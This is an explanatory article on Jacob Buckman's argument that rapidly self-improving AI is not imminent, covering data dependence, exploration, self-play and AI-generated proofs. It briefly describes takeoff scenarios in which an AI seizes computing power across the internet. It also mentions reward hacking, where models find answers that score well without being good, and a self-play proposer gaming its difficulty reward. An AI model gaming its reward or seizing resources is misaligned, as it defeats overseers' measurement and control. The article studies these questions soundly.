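# Jacob Buckman's case against near-term rapidly self-improving AI

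## Jacob Buckman and the 2023 debate over self-improving AI

Rapidly self-improving AI is a hypothetical AI that would improve its own abilities, with each gain speeding the next, and far surpass people within about a year. Jacob Buckman, a machine learning researcher, argued in essays on his website that nobody was close to building it. His argument depends on his view of where AI systems get the data they learn from, so the basics of how they learn come first.

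Buckman has worked on these methods directly. A conference profile, Deep Tech Week's *Jacob Buckman*, lists posts at Microsoft Research and Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. He took bachelor's and master's degrees at Carnegie Mellon University and pursued a doctorate at McGill University and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. Much of his published research is on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In 2023 he and Carles Gelada founded Manifest AI, which develops models that can take in very long inputs. He discusses this work in a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025).

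### How AI systems learn

Training adjusts a model until it captures the patterns in a dataset, which is a collection of examples. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Suppose the dataset contains the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees", and after "Water boils at 100" the model gives "degrees" a probability of 0.1. The training program scores that prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 2.3, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the score. At a probability of 0.5, the score would be about 0.7. Today's largest models repeat this process for tens of trillions of tokens or more. They learn grammar, facts and some programming skill, since all of these help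 to predict text. In ordinary training, the examples exist beforehand and the model's predictions do not change them.

In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions produce its training data. A program learning the video game Pong, for example, takes the screen as input, moves a paddle, and receives a reward of +1 when it wins a point and −1 when it loses one. Its policy, the rule that picks a move for each screen, starts out more or less random. Training makes the moves that led to rewards more likely, and the updated policy then plays more games, which become the next batch of data. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which is common in research on Atari games, a point won 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a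 point won immediately.

Such a system learns only from what it happens to try. If a game gives a single reward at the end of a long maze, a random policy may never reach it, leaving the system nothing to learn from. Researchers use the term "exploration" for choosing which new experiences to seek. Engineers often work around the problem by hand, adding smaller rewards along the route or building a simulator where practice takes few resources. This takes human work and changes the task, so the best policy for the altered game may do badly in the original.

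Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, parameters and data with the same basic method. OpenAI's GPT series is the usual example. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so each model used roughly 70 times as much computing as the one before. Users could see the improvement each time. Whether that speaks well of the method is open to argument, since in most fields people would expect using 70 times the resources to produce a visible improvement. But by 2023 the pattern had held twice in a row, and it was natural to ask what another 70-fold increase would bring.

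### From Good's argument to fast takeoff

In 1965, long before language models, the British mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might take over their own improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

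"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises support the claim that the machine can build a better successor, but they do not establish how much better the successor would be or how long it would take to build. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) addresses this gap in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that its growth would then speed up and stay fast.

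A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Let I be the ability of the best AI system. If a fixed group of human researchers adds m units of ability a year, I grows linearly. If AI does the research, and an AI twice as able makes progress twice as fast, the yearly gain is m × I and ability grows exponentially, like savings when the interest is reinvested. With stronger returns, such as a yearly gain proportional to I², growth is hyperbolic and I reaches infinity at a finite date. With weaker returns, such as a gain proportional to the square root of I, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. AI improves itself in the last three cases, but they lead to very different futures.

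Exponential growth is not necessarily fast either. As Thorstad points out, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. To do so in one year, it would have to double about every five weeks. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, growth is hyperbolic. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" only if it lasted minutes, hours or days. The term is now commonly used more loosely, for a passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in months or less.

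Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, did more than anyone to turn Good's remark into a detailed forecast. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a short history of the idea, credits Yudkowsky with making recursive self-improvement a central concern of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that past progress is a poor guide to what a self-improving system would do, because human brains stay about the same while they improve technology. Such a system's progress should either stall, because improvements fail to yield further improvements, or accelerate rapidly. Gradual progress would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

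People in this debate call the runaway case a hard takeoff. The reference article *Intelligence explosion* describes the stereotypical route as an AI rewriting its own software, but its definition also covers an AI that seizes computing power across the internet or invents better hardware. This matters for any argument that one ingredient is missing, because an AI short of one input might make progress through another.

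People who took the risks of AI seriously disagreed about this well before GPT-4. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems would come before the decisive one, but did not find this reassuring. He compared them to a nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction an hour before the first one that did. The two camps were closer than they sound, since Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

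### Helping, automating and accelerating

People discussing "self-improving AI" often conflate three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI does all of it, and that the process accelerates. Some of these claims have much more evidence than others.

AI helps with AI research. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's systems, up from a few percent before early 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code each quarter as a few years earlier. Yet Anthropic also said of recursive self-improvement, in remarks quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, "We are not there yet". Code is one input to AI research, so eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much progress.

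For AI to do all of the research, it would have to choose the questions, obtain the data, run the experiments, judge the results and train its successor, all without people. The share of the work done by AI is a poor measure of how near this is. If AI does 99 percent of the work but has to wait for people to do the other 1 percent, the whole process may still move only as fast as people do their part.

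Acceleration is also distinct from full automation. A fully automated laboratory could produce improvements at a steady rate, or at a falling one if good ideas became harder to find. Progress could also speed up for a while with people still involved, because their tools were getting better. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, makes a similar distinction in *Lossy self-improvement*. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, in which models keep improving themselves, and that the loop must also be self-amplifying, so that the next models yield bigger improvements. Lambert thinks self-improvement is real but does not expect a fast takeoff. These views are consistent because a fast takeoff needs acceleration that lasts through many doublings.

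### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on university-level exams, and it could write working programs. Within weeks, enthusiasts were building software around it that let it set and carry out its own tasks. One such project, AutoGPT, drew attention partly because its creator said that GPT had written the code. The software did not change GPT-4's parameters, so this was far from a model redesigning itself, but it gave people something concrete to picture.

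Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the number later passed 20,000. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signers objected to the race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", in other words scaling, and did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

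The signers' worries ranged from misinformation and the mass automation of jobs to superintelligence that could endanger civilization. Self-improvement was one possible route from GPT-4 to such a superintelligence, and some people thought the matter was urgent because of it. They reasoned that each large increase in scale had brought abilities the previous model lacked, and that GPT-4 could program, which is much of what AI research involves. A sufficiently larger model might therefore be able to design its own successor, and nobody could say in advance how large it would have to be. If self-improvement then proceeded as Yudkowsky described, there would be little time to react.

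The argument is weakest in the step from programming to designing a successor. A model might "design the next version" only by ordering more computing power and automating the collection of more text, which could easily bring diminishing returns. Finding a better method of learning is harder, and GPT-4's exam results were little evidence that a model could do it. But the sceptics could not show that the next model would lack this ability. OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5 at the time.

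Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down all large training runs. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, complained in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* (2023) about signers who wanted a pause while still playing down or ridiculing what GPT could do. He found their position harder to understand than the view that GPT-4 was terrifying because it was so impressive. Others were impressed by the models but expected no explosion from them. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, for instance, predicted that recursive self-improvement would have minimal effect in the near term, and that progress would flatten out well short of superhuman AI until researchers found ways to add abilities such as memory and iterative exploration.

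Buckman belongs with this last group. He argued that AI was not close to improving itself rapidly, because its progress depended on datasets that people build.

Buckman's thesis concerns only rapid self-improvement in the near term. AI might still improve itself slowly, or rapidly at some later date, once researchers have found a way around its dependence on people. The thesis also does not imply that AI is harmless, since misinformation and job losses, two of the dangers that worried the letter's signers, do not require a model that can improve itself.

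## Buckman's argument that AI depends on datasets built by people

Buckman put his thesis in the title of a 2023 essay, *We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI*. An earlier essay, *An Actually-Good Argument Against Naive AI Scaling*, has a related target, the expectation that scaling alone will be enough. Many researchers share the thought behind the thesis, and in its general form the argument from data runs as follows:

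1. Given enough good data, current methods can match the best people at any task, and surpass them at some.
2. People build that data.
3. No good method builds it automatically, because exploration is an unsolved problem.
4. Human effort therefore sets the pace, and a rapid ascent would need at least one breakthrough.

These steps reconstruct the data argument in general. The wording and the examples below are not Buckman's, and he may defend the thesis differently, so an objection to one of the premises does not necessarily apply to his argument.

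### What a dataset can teach

Someone who accepts Premise 1 can take GPT-4's exam results, and anything later models have done, at face value and ask where the data came from. But the word "good" could make the premise impossible to refute, because whenever a model fails, a defender can say that its data was not good enough. The premise therefore needs an independent definition of good data. A reasonable one is that data is good if it covers the situations in which people will use the model. Researchers call the range of situations in the data the "training distribution."

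Coverage matters because of what training measures. For a dataset of N examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, training looks for a model f that makes the average loss small:

average loss = (1/N) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(x_N), y_N)]

This formula includes only inputs from the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. A model that has learned to add and a model that has memorized the 8,100 answers both get a perfect score. Only the first can add three-digit numbers, but the loss doesn't show which one training has produced.

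Almost every long question that people put to a language model is worded in a way nobody has written before, and the models usually cope. Their design and training procedure favour some solutions over others, and the favoured solutions often work in new cases. So the data argument fails if taken literally, and has to be about situations that differ from the training data by more than new wording. Nobody can reliably predict how large a difference a model will tolerate, which makes this one of the weaker parts of the argument.

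Rare problems also have little influence on training because the loss is averaged over all examples. If a certain kind of problem makes up one in a million examples, cutting the loss on it from 10 to 0.1 lowers the average by only about 0.00001. An engineer who raises the share of such problems to one in a hundred gives them ten thousand times the weight. Much of what people do when they build a dataset is choose what to include and how often.

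One way a model can surpass the people it learns from is by pooling their judgments. If three doctors each diagnose correctly 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, so a model that learns the majority view will be more accurate than any one of them. But pooling cannot supply a diagnosis that no doctor has thought of, so the system needs some other source of information for that.

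### Choosing from a fixed record

Some of Buckman's technical work examines the harm caused by missing data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) considers a system that must choose a policy using a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without trying any actions itself. A hospital is in this position if it wants to derive a treatment rule from old patient files without running a trial.

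The obvious method is to estimate from the record how well each policy would do and pick the one with the highest estimate. This can lead to a much worse policy than the best one available. Suppose there are 1,000 slot machines that pay either a dollar or nothing. The record contains 1,000 plays of one machine, which paid out 700 times. Each of the other 999 machines pays half the time, but the record contains only one play of each. About 500 of them will have a perfect score. The obvious method picks one of those and earns an average of 50 cents a play, when the first machine would have earned about 70.

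The general problem takes only a line of algebra. Write V(p) for the true value of policy p and E(p) for its estimated value. Let p* be the best policy and q the one with the highest estimate. Since E(q) is at least as large as E(p*),

V(p*) − V(q) ≤ [V(p*) − E(p*)] + [E(q) − V(q)]

The left side is how much the system loses by choosing q. The first bracket is the amount by which the record underestimates the best policy's value, and the second is the amount by which it overestimates the value of q. Because any policy might turn out to be q, the system can guarantee a small loss in advance only if the record does not badly overestimate the value of any policy. Buckman and colleagues identify this demanding condition for naive methods, which may need the dataset to be informative about the value of every policy.

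They propose pessimism, which means choosing the policy that would do best in the worst world compatible with the data. In the algebra, this replaces E(p) with a cautious figure L(p) that is never above the true value. The second bracket can then never be positive, and the loss is at most V(p*) − L(p*). Now the record only has to be informative about the best policy, or about one nearly as good. For the slot machines, a standard statistical bound that holds for all 1,000 at once with 95 percent confidence gives the well-tested machine a cautious value of about 63 cents. The bound for the others is zero, so the pessimist picks the right machine. Buckman and colleagues also tested the theory on a small grid world and on four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games.

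A pessimist would never find out if one of the 999 barely tested machines really paid 90 cents. A system that can gather its own data should often try options that might be good instead, because it can correct a wrong guess after a few plays. The paper's guarantees cover systems that cannot gather their own data. They explain why a dataset's coverage matters so much, but they do not show that an AI collecting its own experience would get stuck, which depends on how well it explores.

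### Who supplies the data now

The claim that people build the data is the best supported of the four premises, at least as a description of current practice. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* rejects the strongest form of the data argument but still describes an industry that relies heavily on people. Developers improve high-quality text from the internet, pay experts for "trajectories" (step-by-step records of someone carrying out a task), and build environments where models practise by reinforcement learning.

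According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, laboratories commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to the questions in a well-known evaluation, though they do not train on the test itself. If a laboratory's next model then does much better on that evaluation, the improvement is real, but it is stronger evidence of what the laboratory bought than of any general gain in the model's ability to learn.

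Researchers who want AI to improve itself describe the same dependence. In *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) writes that the capabilities of modern language models remain "fundamentally capped by their human creators". One reason Yang gives is that training relies heavily on a finite supply of human-generated data. Another is that, after their main training, models learn inefficiently from small, specialized collections of text. This inefficiency makes the reliance on human data worse. A new engineer can read a company's manual once and start work, but a model may need the same facts in many different forms, which somebody has to provide, before it can use them.

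The amount of human work needed to produce training data varies widely, though. An expert who writes out a solution produces one example, while an engineer who builds a practice environment with automatic scoring produces something a model can attempt millions of times. People are necessary in both cases, but an hour of the engineer's work yields far more data. A defender of the argument should therefore measure how many human hours each new ability requires and whether that number is falling.

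### Why exploration is hard

Those who expect a rapid takeoff think AI will take over this work as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes their scenario, in which AI becomes good enough at coding and AI research to automate its own development. Within a few months, it produces synthetic data (training data made by a model instead of people) and learning environments for the next generation. Premise 3 is that nobody has a good method for this step.

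A model cannot improve just by training on whatever it writes. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent chance to a coin landing heads. If it generates a thousand imaginary tosses, about 700 will be heads, and training on them will leave its estimate at about 70 percent, even if the real coin is fair. It needs new information, such as the result of a real toss or a check on its answers. If the model acts in the world to get that information, it has to choose which actions are worth trying.

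An invented example shows how hard that choice can be. A lock opens after 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row and gives no sign of progress until then. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so random search takes about a million tries on average, or 17 minutes at a thousand tries a second. With 40 choices, it takes about 1.1 trillion tries, or 35 years at the same rate. But someone who knows the combination can show the system how to open either lock with a single demonstration.

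Small changes in what the searcher knows make an enormous difference:

| What the searcher has to go on | Average tries, 20 choices | Average tries, 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the lock opens | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| A click after each correct choice | 11 | 21 |
| No click, but each guess has a 90% chance of being right | about 8 | about 68 |
| One human demonstration | 1 | 1 |

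If the lock clicks after each correct choice, every failed try reveals one more step of the combination, so the number of tries grows in proportion to the length of the lock instead of doubling with every added choice. But somebody has to build a lock that clicks. The third row is closer to a language model's situation. The model has read a great deal about locks, so it rarely guesses at random, and this can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible. That knowledge came from human data, and it helps only where the new problem resembles what people have written about. If the model's reading misled it, so that each guess had only a 40 percent chance of being right, the 20-choice lock would take about 91 million tries, far more than if it chose by tossing a coin.

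Reinforcement learning researchers faced a real version of this lock in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system, which matched or beat a professional games tester at many of the other games, scored zero. In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI trained a program from a single human demonstration. They started it near the end of the recorded game, a few correct moves from a reward, then moved the starting point back a little at a time, so that it had to find only a few new moves at each stage. It scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result.

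The game also provides evidence against Buckman's argument. A later method called Go-Explore scored more than 40,000 points with no demonstration. It kept a list of the places it had reached, returned to promising ones, and explored from there. So the steps needed to solve a long problem don't always have to come from people. In its best-known form, though, Go-Explore relied on restoring the game to an exact saved state. A chemist cannot return a spoiled reaction to an earlier state, and a company cannot undo a failed product launch.

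The board game Go is the usual counterexample to this argument. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game with no human examples. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody built that dataset in the ordinary sense, but people did supply the rules of Go, which provide a perfect simulator that takes very little computation to run and determine who has won. Playing against itself also gives the system an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so, unlike with the lock, even a beginner wins about half its games and always has something to learn from.

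A defender of premise 3 can therefore treat Go as a special case, which seems fair as long as special cases stay rare. Mathematics and programming share some of Go's advantages, because a program can often check the answer, and laboratories now train models on such checks. The most important open question about this premise is how far this kind of training can extend to other fields. For designing a good school or a successful drug, the "rules" would have to include how children or human bodies respond, which is what the data was needed to learn.

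Models also show signs of getting better at exploration itself. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games, each with its own unstated laws that a model has to work out by experimenting. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads the results as showing "some creative intuition" in Fable, one of the company's models. This is evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what people have shown them. It is weaker evidence about research, since each game is a small, self-contained world where a failed experiment wastes little time or effort.

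Exploration is unsolved in the sense that no known method explores well in every setting, but AI can make useful data for itself in some settings. Buckman's data argument therefore depends on whether the settings where AI explores badly include ones it would have to master to improve itself rapidly.

### From a missing method to a slow pace

If all of this holds, preparing data would be the bottleneck. Suppose experts need six months to prepare the data for a new ability, and training takes one month. Training ten times as fast would shorten the whole job only from seven months to a little over six.

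The "therefore" in premise 4 still relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that each further gain will require about as much human work as the last. Better learning algorithms would weaken this assumption, because a model that needs fewer examples needs fewer people to write them. The second is that a method for automatic data collection will be hard to find, even with AI systems helping to look for it. Without that assumption, "we lack a method for automatic data collection" does not imply "we are not close". Breakthroughs can come quickly, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge, where researchers had nearly solved the problem three years after a leading system scored nothing. Informed people disagree about how hard the method will be to find, and the first three premises do not settle the question.

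### Buckman's later work on memory

Since 2023 Buckman has mostly spoken in public about a different obstacle, AI's lack of long memory. Manifest AI believes this is the missing piece, according to the description of Machine Minds' podcast interview *The Missing Architecture Behind Autonomous AI with Jacob Buckman*. The company wants systems that can work and learn continuously for hours, days or longer. Machine Minds also reports that Buckman rejects the idea that connecting many short-lived AI agents can substitute for a single system with a lasting memory.

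The technical problem is how most language models, which use a design called the transformer, handle their input. For each token it processes, a transformer stores a "key", a list of numbers that works like a label, and a "value", which holds the content. To process a new token, it computes a "query", compares it with every stored key, and mixes the stored values according to how well their keys match the query. Each token adds another key and value, so later tokens take more computation to process. An input of 64,000 tokens requires about two billion comparisons in total, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

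Manifest AI's alternative, power retention, replaces the growing record with a state of fixed size. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) is the research paper behind it. The trick depends on how the system scores a match. An ordinary transformer multiplies the query and key together, number by number, adds up the products and takes the exponential of the result. Power retention raises the result to a fixed power instead. With the power 2, and only two numbers in each list, the score for a query (a, b) and a key (c, d) is

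(ac + bd)² = a²·c² + 2ab·cd + b²·d²

In each term on the right, one factor depends only on the query and the other only on the key. As the system reads each token, it can therefore multiply the token's key factors by its value, add the results to a running total, and discard the token. For a new query, the system uses the total to get the same answer as going back over every past token. Each step takes the same amount of work however long the input is. A higher power gives a larger total, which can keep more of the past distinct.

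The drawback is that a state of fixed size has to hold an ever longer past, so some details will blur together. Whether this matters depends on the task and the size of the state. According to TWIML AI, the promised speedups are more than tenfold in training and more than a hundredfold in running the finished model. Manifest AI has also released PowerCoder, a coding model with 3 billion parameters that it adapted from an existing transformer called StarCoder.

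Long memory might reduce the need for some datasets built by people. The description of Eye on AI's *Why the Future of AI Won’t Be Built on Transformers* (2025), another interview with Buckman, discusses how in-context learning could replace frequent fine-tuning. In-context learning means learning from material in the input without changing the model's parameters, while fine-tuning is further training on a new dataset. An assistant that remembered months of work for one company might learn its procedures on the job, without anyone first assembling a dataset of them. It would still have to come across the right experiences, which would be as hard as before, because better memory would only keep it from repeating failed attempts.

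None of these descriptions mentions the 2023 argument. AI could easily lack both long memory and a way to build its own datasets, so the change of emphasis is not a retraction. The two problems may even be connected. Summify's *Beyond Transformers with Power Retention* reports that the value of long memory depends on the dataset, though it is a machine-written summary of an interview about the method and only a rough guide to what the speakers said. Most documents on the internet are short and give a model little practice at remembering. Manifest AI was looking for partners with longer records, such as those of people doing administrative work or writing code.

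## How far AI can now produce its own training data

When Buckman published the essay on 26 April 2023, laboratories relied heavily on people to write the solutions that language models learned to reason from. Laboratories can now do without many of those solutions by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem and a program scores them. The model produces most of the text it learns from at this stage of training, which casts doubt on the premise that people have to build the data.

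### Learning from a program's verdict

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. They called the result R1-Zero.

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each one. A program compared the final answer with the known answer, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave the attempt 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. (It also gave some credit for following the required layout.) Training then made an attempt more or less likely according to how it compared with the other 15:

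advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets nearly +4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps, making about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent, far above the average human competitor's. The model also started writing longer solutions, checking its work and trying alternatives, although the reward depended only on the answer and the layout.

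People still supplied a lot of the material. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by software. Each problem needed an answer key or a set of tests, though DeepSeek automated some of this work. When a programming contest had not published its tests, DeepSeek had an older model write candidate tests, then kept those that people's correct submissions passed and faulty ones failed.

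The starting model was just as important. If it has a 15 percent chance of solving a question, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 93 percent of the time. If its chance is one in a million, only about one group of 16 in 62,500 will contain a success, and the model will hardly improve. DeepSeek's researchers think the model could produce plausible solutions because its original training text included a large amount of mathematics and code. They also found that some web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from other AI systems as well as from people.

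### Models that write their own problems

Of these inputs, the problems look easiest to automate. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to propose and solve programming tasks. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output. The model then has to work out a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples.

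Python also filters the proposals. A program has to run without errors, avoid a list of risky system packages, and give the same output when run twice. The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that tasks the solver always or never gets right earn nothing. A task solved once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125.

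Zhao and colleagues gave the system one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters then rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the model had not practised directly. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 5.7 points and then seemed to level off, while one with 14 billion gained 13.2. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since all these models had already learned from large collections of text and code.

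The experiment is weaker evidence that a model can decide what to study. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the average score for a related model fell by just 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) later found no benefit in mathematics from rewarding the proposer. The score was 47.7 percent with the reward and 48.0 without it, though the second figure comes from a single run. Difficulty is a poor measure of what a task teaches. Multiplying two very long numbers is difficult, but a thousand such exercises would not help much with geometry.

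*CompassPlay* replaces that reward with a comparison to 32 existing mathematics problems. For each proposed task, the system calculates how training on it would change the solver's parameters, and rewards the proposer if the change points in the same direction as training on the 32 problems would. Average scores were 1.5 points higher in programming and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with the *Absolute Zero* reward. So a small set of human-written problems can guide a large amount of practice generated by AI. In a separate experiment on theorem proving, the proposer could see its reference theorem, and at one point 96 percent of its usable proposals were near copies of that theorem.

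In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why such systems stop improving in longer runs. They used 3,323 theorems written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a "Conjecturer" wrote a simpler related one. The solver attempted both, and Lean checked the proofs. The researchers also added a "Guide", a copy of the original model that scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward was the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score like the one in *Absolute Zero*.

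Without the Guide, the Conjecturer eventually produced almost nothing but statements of the form "A or B or C", with conclusions nearly ten times the usual length. These statements satisfied the difficulty score and gave the solver more usable practice than before, but the solver proved fewer of the original theorems. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1 percent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. That gap is small, given that the fitted limit moved by about 1.1 percent when the researchers dropped half the data points. The new system's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is clearer, since it proved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary method never proved.

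Bailey and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model overtook a 671-billion-parameter one. The larger model had four tries at each theorem, while the smaller had eight in each of about 200 rounds and got credit for any success, so the result is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics. It does show that a much smaller model can make up for its size with practice. People chose the target theorems and wrote the Guide's instructions after reading its output and looking for flaws. The researchers expect harder problems to require a Guide that also learns.

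### Synthetic text

Some synthetic data can be produced without correct answers to check it against. In the Stanford thesis on continually self-improving AI, Yang (2026) uses a model to expand a small collection of documents into a larger, more varied one, so that a model trained on it can learn more of the contents. With a company manual, for example, this saves people from having to restate the contents in many forms, but it adds no new facts.

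Yang also shows that a model with a fixed supply of human text can generate more text for its own basic training without copying a more polished model. In a third part of the thesis, AI searches through more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. All this still starts from human data. In the thesis defence slides, Yang defines a continually self-improving AI as one that improves itself better than its creators can improve it, but assumes it has first been trained on "much of human knowledge".

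Researchers used to worry more that models trained on model-written text would deteriorate, as rare facts disappeared and small errors accumulated. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* calls the worry about this "model collapse" outdated, because developers can avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different models as teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Jung (2026), in *The Science of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, finds that demand for high-quality text has outgrown what people write, and that the field increasingly relies on synthetic text instead.

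### Proofs that nobody had found

In 2026 AI systems settled several questions that had defeated the best human experts, which is evidence that human data does not limit a model to what those experts can do. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so they were still contributing at the model's level at that point.

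In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems. One concerned quantum parallel repetition. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theoretical computer scientist Yuen (2026) recalled spending a couple of years on it in graduate school. In September, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

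On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. As rumours of the proof spread, three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

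In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She texted him that the new proof felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, and said that it introduces a completely new construction. A construction new to her is very unlikely to have been in the training data. The proof has a Lean version, so mathematicians can know it is correct before they understand it. When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, almost nobody understood any of the new proofs.

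Lean also removes an obstacle to training. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's mathematics problems because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Once a theorem is written in Lean, a program can check any number of attempted proofs, including ones no person could follow.

These results are strong evidence that AI can surpass the best people, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence that it no longer needs human data. The October results came from an unreleased internal model, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and readers cannot tell from a proof how much expert-written material the model was trained on. People had also posed the famous questions. Erdős's conjecture gave the model a precise target, and choosing a good target is a large part of mathematical research.

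### Paying for data where no program can check

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A program can check a business plan's arithmetic, but it cannot easily determine whether the plan is good. For general questions, DeepSeek trained another model to score R1's answers for helpfulness. With enough training, a model will find answers that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. For tasks without a reliable signal, it used human annotation to create examples.

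Other laboratories buy much of the data they need, and now spend billions of dollars a year on it, according to Transformer. Transformer also reports guesses that they use about 20 percent of their computing power to generate data. If both figures are roughly right, laboratories make a lot of data by machine but still pay people for the rest.

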